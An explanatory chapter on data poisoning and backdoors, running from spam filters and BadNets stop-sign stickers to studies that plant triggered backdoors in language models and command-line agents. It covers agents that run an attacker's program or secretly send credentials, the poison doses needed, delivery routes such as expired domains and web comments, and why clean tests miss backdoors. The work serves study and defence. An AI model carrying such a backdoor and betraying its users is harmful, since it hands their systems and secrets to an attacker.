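A neural network has far too many weights to calculate them in one go like this, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes an example z, or more often a small batch, and works out the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ; z). This is the direction of change in the weights θ that would increase the loss on z fastest. The algorithm then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

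θ_new = θ − α∇ℓ(θ; z)

Here α is the step size. After the step, the model's answer to z is slightly closer to z's label, whether or not that label is correct.

The step also changes the model's answers to other inputs. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measured this effect. For some other example z′, the loss falls by approximately

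α∇ℓ(θ; z′) · ∇ℓ(θ; z)

The dot multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. The total is positive if the two examples pull the weights in similar directions, so training on z improves the model's answer to z′. If they pull in opposite directions, the total is negative and the answer gets worse. Garima and colleagues compared this approximation with the actual change in loss at each step for 100 handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978.

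The total influence of z on the model's answer to z′ is the sum of these effects over every training step that uses z. Planted examples that push the answer in the same direction therefore reinforce one another. Each also acts many times, because training goes through the data repeatedly. Garima and colleagues trained their networks for 270 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate the example of the stop sign with the sticker. Its output is the sum of a, if the image shows a stop sign, and b, if there is a sticker. An output below zero means "stop" and one above zero means "speed limit". The training targets are −1 for "stop" and +1 for "speed limit", and the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. After training on clean stop signs, a is −1 and b is still 0, because none of those signs had a sticker.

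The attacker plants one photograph of a stop sign with a sticker and labels it "speed limit". The model's output for this photograph is −1 and the target is +1, so with α = 0.1 the first step raises both a and b by 0.2. Training on the clean stop signs then returns a to −1 but doesn't affect b, because those signs have no sticker. The next time the model trains on the planted photograph, b rises by another 0.18, then by 0.162, and so on. After seven steps on that photograph, b is about 1.04, and the model reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit. If training continues, the weights settle at a = −1 and b = 2, which fit every example, including the planted one.

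In the spam filter, planted messages had to outweigh legitimate ones in an average. Here the clean photographs hardly offset the planted ones, and adding a million more clean stop signs would still leave the final value of b at 2. In a real network, the effects of clean and planted images are less separate, because a trigger shares some features with ordinary images.

### Three aims of a poisoner

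*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The developer looks for the weights that minimise the loss on all the training data, including the planted examples. The attacker anticipates this and looks for examples to plant that will lead the developer to the most harmful weights. What counts as harmful depends on the attacker's aim.

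An attacker who wants to degrade a model's overall performance tries to increase its error on ordinary inputs, for example by planting high-scoring messages in the spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on a real type of spam filter, in which the planted spam contained long sequences of words from legitimate emails. The filter then began to block legitimate mail, which gives its owner a reason to switch it off.

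Other attackers want errors only on chosen cases. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block one competitor's emails. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding the chosen case, or close copies of it, to the training data with the wrong label. The attacker doesn't need access to the input later, because the competitor will send the emails anyway. The target can also be a whole group, such as all records that share certain characteristics.

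A backdoor makes a model produce an error on any input that contains the trigger. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), the attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and otherwise performs about as well as a model trained on clean data. The attacker decides when the failure happens by adding the trigger to an input.

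Attackers can pursue these aims against language models as well as classifiers. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that language models learn to behave harmfully even when only a small fraction of their training data is poisoned.

### General degradation: the warfarin study

The warfarin example in Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue of failures comes from Jagielski and colleagues, who drew 1,400 records from a public dataset of 5,700 patients. They trained linear regression models to predict a patient's weekly dose of the blood thinner from demographic details, genetic variants and other medicines. The models, which were never used to set a real patient's dose, multiply each of these inputs by a weight and add up the results.

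A third of the records formed the training set. The simulated attacker added false records until they made up between 4% and 20% of that set. The attacker chose every value in the false records but stayed within the range of the real data. At 20%, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under LASSO, a common type of regression, and by at least 151% under ridge, another common type. For one patient in ten, it changed by at least 359% under LASSO and 460% under ridge.

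The 75% change quoted in the catalogue comes from a smaller attack with 8% poisoned data, which would be about 40 false records. Jagielski and colleagues report this figure in one sentence without specifying the type of regression, so the results at 20% poisoning are better documented.

Linear regression is an easy target for the same reason as the spam filter. It minimises squared error, so a record pulls on the weights in proportion to its distance from the model's prediction, and the attacker can place records far away. The attack was weaker on a set of loan records that did not fit a straight line well to begin with, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that planted records could not stand out as far from such scattered data. A defence that repeatedly dropped the records with the largest errors and refitted the model usually kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. *Data Poisoning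 Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) returned to warfarin with only 2% of the data poisoned, and a trimming defence also significantly reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose.

The attacker did not need the hospital's own records. When Jagielski and colleagues made the false records from a substitute dataset, the model's error on the warfarin task was 9% higher than under the original attack with LASSO regression and 30% higher with ridge regression.

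### Clean-label poisoning: false lessons from true labels

The false records in the warfarin study contained false doses. In clean-label poisoning, every planted example looks correctly labelled, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

An altered training image can change how a network classifies a different image if the network represents the two similarly. The network's layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws a boundary between categories in the space of those features. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker imperceptibly alters a photograph of a dog until its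 features resemble those of the fish. A human labeller sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". Training then shifts the boundary so that the altered picture falls on the dog side, and the fish, whose features are close by, ends up there too. The photograph of the fish is unaltered and need not appear in the training data.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one planted image among 1,800 unaltered ones. The network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on the other test images, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2% and never by more than 0.4%.

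The perfect score depended on favourable conditions. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network, whose weights the attacker knew. That layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the planted one. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, a single planted image barely moved the boundary. The earlier layers adapted instead, moving the planted image's features back among those of its true category. Attacks with about 50 planted images, each with a faint overlay of the target, succeeded up to 60% of the time.

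Later work relaxed these conditions. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) designed planted images that also worked on networks whose details the attacker did not know. *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated clean-label poisoning of networks trained from random starting weights.

Clean-label attacks matter because many people who contribute data do not control how it is labeled. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform, but antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious. Clean-label attacks can also degrade a model's general performance or create a backdoor, though a clean-label backdoor typically needs more planted examples than one with false labels.

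### BadNets and the first backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor poisoning. In its scenario, a customer designs a network, pays somebody else to train it, and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on private data. A dishonest trainer therefore has to insert the backdoor without lowering accuracy or changing the design.

In one experiment, researchers copied some training images of handwritten digits, added a small mark in one corner of each copy, and changed the labels so that each marked digit counted as the next one up. The network trained on this data misread 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% for a network trained on unaltered data. It gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99% of marked digits. The researchers also tested attacks that made a network misread one particular digit as another, covering all 90 possible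 pairs. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained on unaltered data.

The road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained networks with three different stickers as triggers.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker that it read as speed limits |
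|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| First sticker | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Second sticker | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Third sticker | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers then put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the road-sign networks that became active only when the sticker was present, much like the weight b in the two-weight model. Some of the backdoor's effect remained after they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

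Gu and colleagues' results depended on more than altered data. Their trainer could change anything in the training process, and could even set the weights by hand. In some of the digit experiments, training succeeded only after they changed the step size and the batch size. Someone who can only contribute data can't make such changes.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Developers usually test a model on examples that they held back from training. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, e the error rate on inputs without it, and E the error rate on inputs with it. The test measures

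(1 − q)e + qE

If no test input contains the attacker's mark, the test result will not reflect the errors the mark causes, even if it causes one every time. In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues confirmed that no original image contained the mark by checking that the corner where they added it was dark in every one. They conclude that testing on clean data alone cannot detect the attack.

A trigger that sometimes occurs naturally is hardly easier to find. If it appears in one image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if it did, the extra mistake would be one among roughly a thousand, because the road-sign network trained on unaltered data already misread about 10% of signs. A bigger test set from the same source would mostly give a more precise estimate of the error rate e.

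A backdoor can even raise a model's test score. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. If an attacker poisoned the dataset before it was split, some of the test images contain the trigger and carry the attacker's labels, so the model's answers on those images are marked correct when they match the attacker's labels.

Accuracy figures are more useful for detecting general degradation, which Vassilev and colleagues say standard measures usually reveal. A warfarin model that doubles people's doses will do badly on any set of unaltered records. An error on one chosen photograph is as hard to spot as a backdoor, because the model's results on the rest of the test set don't change.

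Backdoors can, however, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy fell by less than 1%, but the network with the second sticker lost almost three percentage points on average, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who knew what accuracy a network without a backdoor could achieve in each category might have become suspicious, but that would not have revealed the sticker.

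### The same mechanism without an attacker

The update rule calculates new weights from the example, its label, the current weights and the step size. The reason the example is in the data doesn't enter the calculation, so accidents can change a model in the same way as attacks.

Accidental mislabelling is the closest counterpart to a deliberate attack on training data. To imitate human mistakes, Garima and colleagues took 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and gave each the wrong label to which a trained model assigned the highest probability. A dog might be labelled a cat, for example, but probably not a lorry. Accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. The network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have learned most of the false ones. People's mistakes may therefore do more harm than random noise, because they tend to fall on the same confusing cases. But nobody has arranged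 these mistakes to serve a purpose, and most of the damage shows up as lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Accidental duplicates give some examples extra weight. If 20 extra copies of a legitimate newsletter that scores 7 enter the spam filter's data, the threshold moves from 5 to about 5.4, even though every label is correct. According to the NSA guidance, near-duplicates, which differ slightly in formatting or abbreviation, are harder to detect than exact copies.

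Data can also become stale. Suppose legitimate messages come to average 4 instead of 2 because customers start to write differently. The threshold should now be 6, but the filter still uses 5 and blocks more good mail than it should. The NSA gives the example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. No one has planted anything, and the training examples were correct when collected, but like poisoned examples, they no longer represent what the owner wants. If the developers retrain on a mixture of old and new data, the old examples pull the weights towards answers that used to be right.

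Spurious correlations are the accidental counterpart of backdoors. A model learns a spurious correlation when a feature happens to accompany a category in the training data, and the feature alone then affects the model's answer. Deer in CIFAR-10 often have antlers, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made models more likely to answer "deer". In their own example, adding a tennis ball to another picture makes a model trained on ImageNet answer "tennis ball", though this is less convincing as an error because the picture then does contain a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural equivalents of most of the types of backdoor that researchers had inserted by poisoning, in both image and language models that nobody had poisoned.

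Khaddaj and colleagues also pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to label them "cat". The same dataset could have arisen without an attack if people often photographed cats in hats. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no one can distinguish a trigger from any other feature without assumptions about what natural data look like or how the attack works.

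One proposed assumption is that an attacker's trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature's strength is how much one more training example containing it changes a model's answers, estimated by comparing models that saw different numbers of such examples. An attacker wants a trigger that works reliably from few examples, so the trigger should be strong by this measure. A natural feature that was stronger would make a better trigger. For example, if antlers were such a feature, someone who discovered this could use them against a model without having touched its training data.

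## How much data must be altered, and can an outsider get it in?

In most of the poisoning experiments described so far, the researchers put the altered examples into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to place the examples where the developers will collect them and get them past the filters, and their effect has to last through post-training. The attacker also needs enough examples. Researchers studying pre-training poisoning used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, that is ten billion tokens, or about 75,000 novels' worth of text.

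### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Large image datasets often list web addresses and captions instead of containing the images, so an attacker can poison them by buying listed domains whose registration has lapsed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 700 million captioned images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some of the domains had already expired.

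Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They logged the requests and answered each with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys domains controls the images hosted there but not the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list. To test whether controlling the images was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked images that had suitable captions and whose domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches images to text. In 60% of cases, the model put a picture they had chosen into the wrong category they intended. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, and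 the maintainers of six datasets have since published digital fingerprints of the images.

An outsider could also use Wikipedia to get altered text into training data. Its rules forbid crawling the live site, so people who train language models use official snapshots. At the time of the study, software copied the English edition twice a month, article by article in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made just before the article was copied would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it soon afterwards.

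They estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For editions in other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected that limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

### A fixed number of documents

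In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

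The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the corpus. They ran every test with three random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

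Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

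With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The strength of the backdoor varied somewhat. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 for all four model sizes. So 250 documents was probably not far above the minimum needed for the smallest model.

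The two-weight model of the stop sign suggests why the share of poisoned data matters so little. Clean documents without the trigger, like the clean photographs without the sticker, do little to change what a language model writes after the trigger. Adding more clean text therefore lowers the share of poison but does little to weaken the association.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training and continued training it on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poison. At every rate, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack took more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate update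 steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one step.

They also poisoned fine-tuning. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant with 8 billion weights, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For a dataset of n examples, p of them poisoned, the team fitted this formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

The formula predicts that an attack will succeed half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, or about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only three or four more when the dataset grows a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may not hold outside the range they tested.

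### Clean training after the poison

Backdoors can fade. Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

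Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked better. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. About 100 such examples brought it below 30% in a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning. But the team could choose these examples because they knew that the backdoor produced German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does has to rely on ordinary safety training, which may not cover it.

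Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to put the gibberish backdoor in a base model. They did not test whether it survives post-training, so 250 documents may not be enough to affect the finished assistant.

### Where the share still matters

*SilentCall* (2026) is a more recent test of whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned an agent's model, which has 4 billion weights, to secretly send the user's credentials to the attacker under a certain condition while doing the requested work. The attacker in this scenario publishes the model and controls all its training, so the study shows how much poisoned data is needed but not whether an outsider could insert it into the training data.

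The 161 runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more, attacks often succeeded. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. The number needed was far higher than the few dozen that were enough for Llama, so there is no universal threshold.

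Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Across four runs with identical data but different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The runs ended with almost the same training loss, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The model learns from clean examples when not to misbehave, so an attacker who wants to remain undetected needs them too.

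For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, clean data does compete directly with the poison, as in the spam filter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

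Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Halder and colleagues proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the poisoned share of the data, around a well-defined optimum, the exponent a should generally equal 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. Larger models were more sensitive to poison. Because the team was measuring overall damage, it needed larger shares of poison than researchers who study backdoors.

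### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia is a small target because it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus for training language models. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They asked whether somebody could poison such an archive by posting comments on other people's pages, and estimated the chance that a comment would end up in the training data.

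They divided the route into three stages. First, the page must have comments. Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% did. Second, the comment must survive when software strips a page down to its main text, which happened in 71.9% of cases. Third, the page must pass the developers' filters. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the remaining pages, language checks 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier 47.1% of those, which leaves about 5.5%. Multiplying the three stages gives

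0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of pages to try is

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting. Most of those 190,000 attempts would be on pages without comments, where the attacker can do nothing. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts (250/(0.719 × 0.055)). But in a larger count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on real sites.

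Whether a page passed the filters depended mostly on its content outside the comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments repeatedly, using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not get through significantly more often.

The two studies are also hard to combine because their poisoned texts differ in length and content. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would carry about 12,500 tokens of poison, a thirtieth of the amount that worked. The comments were also readable questions and answers, not gibberish. The 190,000 pages are therefore best read as the effort needed to get 250 short comments into a corpus, and those comments may not be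 enough to create a backdoor.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how well four kinds of poison survived the rewriting. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. For a backdoor meant to make a model give harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would remove most of the poison that Souly and colleagues used but leave most of the poison that resembles ordinary opinion.

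Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements does not get an attacker's text into training data, although it looks like an easier route because anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the adverts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared, but 75.9% of the slots held a separate embedded page whose content the browser hides from the page around it. Another 5.6% contained text, none of which an advertiser had written.

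### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned data through the whole process of building an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned only this pretraining stage. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks.

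The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command to run whatever program the attacker had put at a certain web address. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that contains a particular company's name and would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the victim's own request would set off the backdoor.

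For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team sampled 32 replies and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. The table shows the results after all post-training, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training data. The figures are averages over three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model size | Natural trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
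| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, though the measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In the largest model, a single reply contained the command 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, 32 tries would succeed on 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts.

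The backdoor survived post-training, and the first step, fine-tuning, made it more effective. With the natural trigger, its average success rate in the largest model was 30.2% after pre-training, 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies with commands, and clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

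Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of replies.

The wording of the poison strongly affected the attack's success. Hu and colleagues obtained these results with documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a manual or a forum answer. When they instead used imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, success with the natural trigger in the model with 4 billion weights fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a fact the model has learned. If so, the more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because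 it looks like ordinary documentation.

Smaller doses had much less effect. In the model with 4 billion weights, the attack with the rare trigger succeeded 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data), but only 0.8% of the time with 50,000. The team used one random seed for each dose and attributes the lower rate at the higher dose to chance. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every model size they tested.

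This does not contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because the two teams' documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues' test with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is a closer match, and it produced a barely detectable backdoor. Their main dose of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It seems far easier to teach a model to produce gibberish on cue than to teach it to issue an exact command and still do so after post-training.

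### Do larger models keep more of the poison, or less?

Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as model size increased, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of the poisoning's effect after post-training. Graf's team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favoured name than to its rival in otherwise identical answers.

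When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the base models preferred the favoured name about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did, with nearly the same effect at every model size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Yet the larger models had received more poison, because Graf and colleagues trained every model on 40 tokens per weight and poisoned the same share of each model's training data. For the largest model, 0.1% was about 52 million tokens, 20 times as many as for the smallest.

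| Study | What the poison taught | Dose in tokens | Model sizes (weights) | Effect of size on the base model | Effect of size after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.6 to 13 billion | Little | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | A preference between rivals, without a trigger | 26,000 to 52 million | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | Little at 0.1% poison, stronger with size at 0.001% | Larger models kept a smaller share |
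| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command after a trigger | 100 million | 0.6 to 4 billion | No clear pattern | Stronger with size |

The difference in behaviour is probably the most important one. Graf and colleagues' poison affects answers to everyday questions, which clean conversations also train, but those conversations hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger. Under the two-weight model, fine-tuning should therefore weaken a general preference more than a backdoor. That explains why Hu and colleagues' attack survived, though not why it became stronger with model size. Hu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that larger models are better at retaining rare associations through post-training.

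The form of the poison also differed. Graf and colleagues used 40 short question-and-answer pairs per experiment, which they must have repeated many thousands of times to reach the higher doses. Hu and colleagues generated a large and varied set of documents. Their imitation conversations, which look more like Graf and colleagues' pairs, mostly failed to survive post-training, so the two studies agree on this point.

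The two studies' model sizes barely overlap, and the downward trend in Graf and colleagues' results comes mainly from models smaller than any that Hu and colleagues trained. The effect that remained after fine-tuning rose from 0.9 points at 709 million weights to 2.6 points at 1.3 billion. At the lowest dose, the remaining effect was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. Differences this small, from 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, are weak evidence of any trend.

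Hu and colleagues' trend also has weaknesses. It is based on three model sizes, and results varied widely between seeds of the same size. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so tokens per weight changed along with size, from about 167 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. Still, every model received the same amount of poison, and the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% is too large to dismiss as noise. For triggered backdoors, this is better evidence about the effect of size than the preference experiment. Settling the question would require testing both kinds of poison with the same training process and model sizes.

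### What remains untested at the largest scale

The largest model that any of these teams poisoned during pre-training had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers of leading models use trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a large commercial model, but fine-tuning is a much shorter process than pre-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues expect models at production scale to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion weights.

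Hu and colleagues name two other gaps. Many developers now give high-quality data more weight in a stage between pre-training and post-training, and nobody knows how well poison survives that stage. The second gap is that the backdoor in their experiments reproduces one fixed command. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it edits, and no one has shown that poison in pre-training can teach this as durably as it teaches a fixed command.

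It is also unclear whether an outsider could deliver enough of the poison that works best. Hu and colleagues' main dose amounts to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to get that many into a corpus through comments. The dose of 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million pages, and with the rare trigger it produced a success rate of 1.4%. Hu and colleagues did not test the natural trigger in their largest model at any dose between 250 documents, where it failed, and 500,000, where it nearly always worked. The smallest dose that would work lies somewhere in that range, and knowing it would show whether this attack is practical for someone who can only post on the web.

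## What is algorithm integrity, and how can it be broken?

Algorithm integrity is the assurance that nobody has improperly altered the training code, settings, weights or software that turn data into a model's behaviour. Attackers can break this integrity by changing the software or the weights it produces. An attacker who poisons training data instead relies on the developers' software to work normally and learn from the bad data.

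### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which other people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the UNIX operating system, explained why reading the source code cannot rule out tampering. His example was an attack on the UNIX login program.

First he altered the compiler so that the login program it compiled would accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then compile this version once, install it, and delete both alterations from the source code. From then on, clean source code for the compiler produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program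 from clean source code.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He wrote that he could have tampered with any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode, where the tampering would be harder still to detect. He called a compiler's deliberate mistranslation of a program a Trojan horse, to distinguish it from an accidental bug.

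The same argument applies to AI models. A company can read every line of its own training code and check every training example, and still get a backdoored model because somebody tampered with a library, a compiler or a chip.

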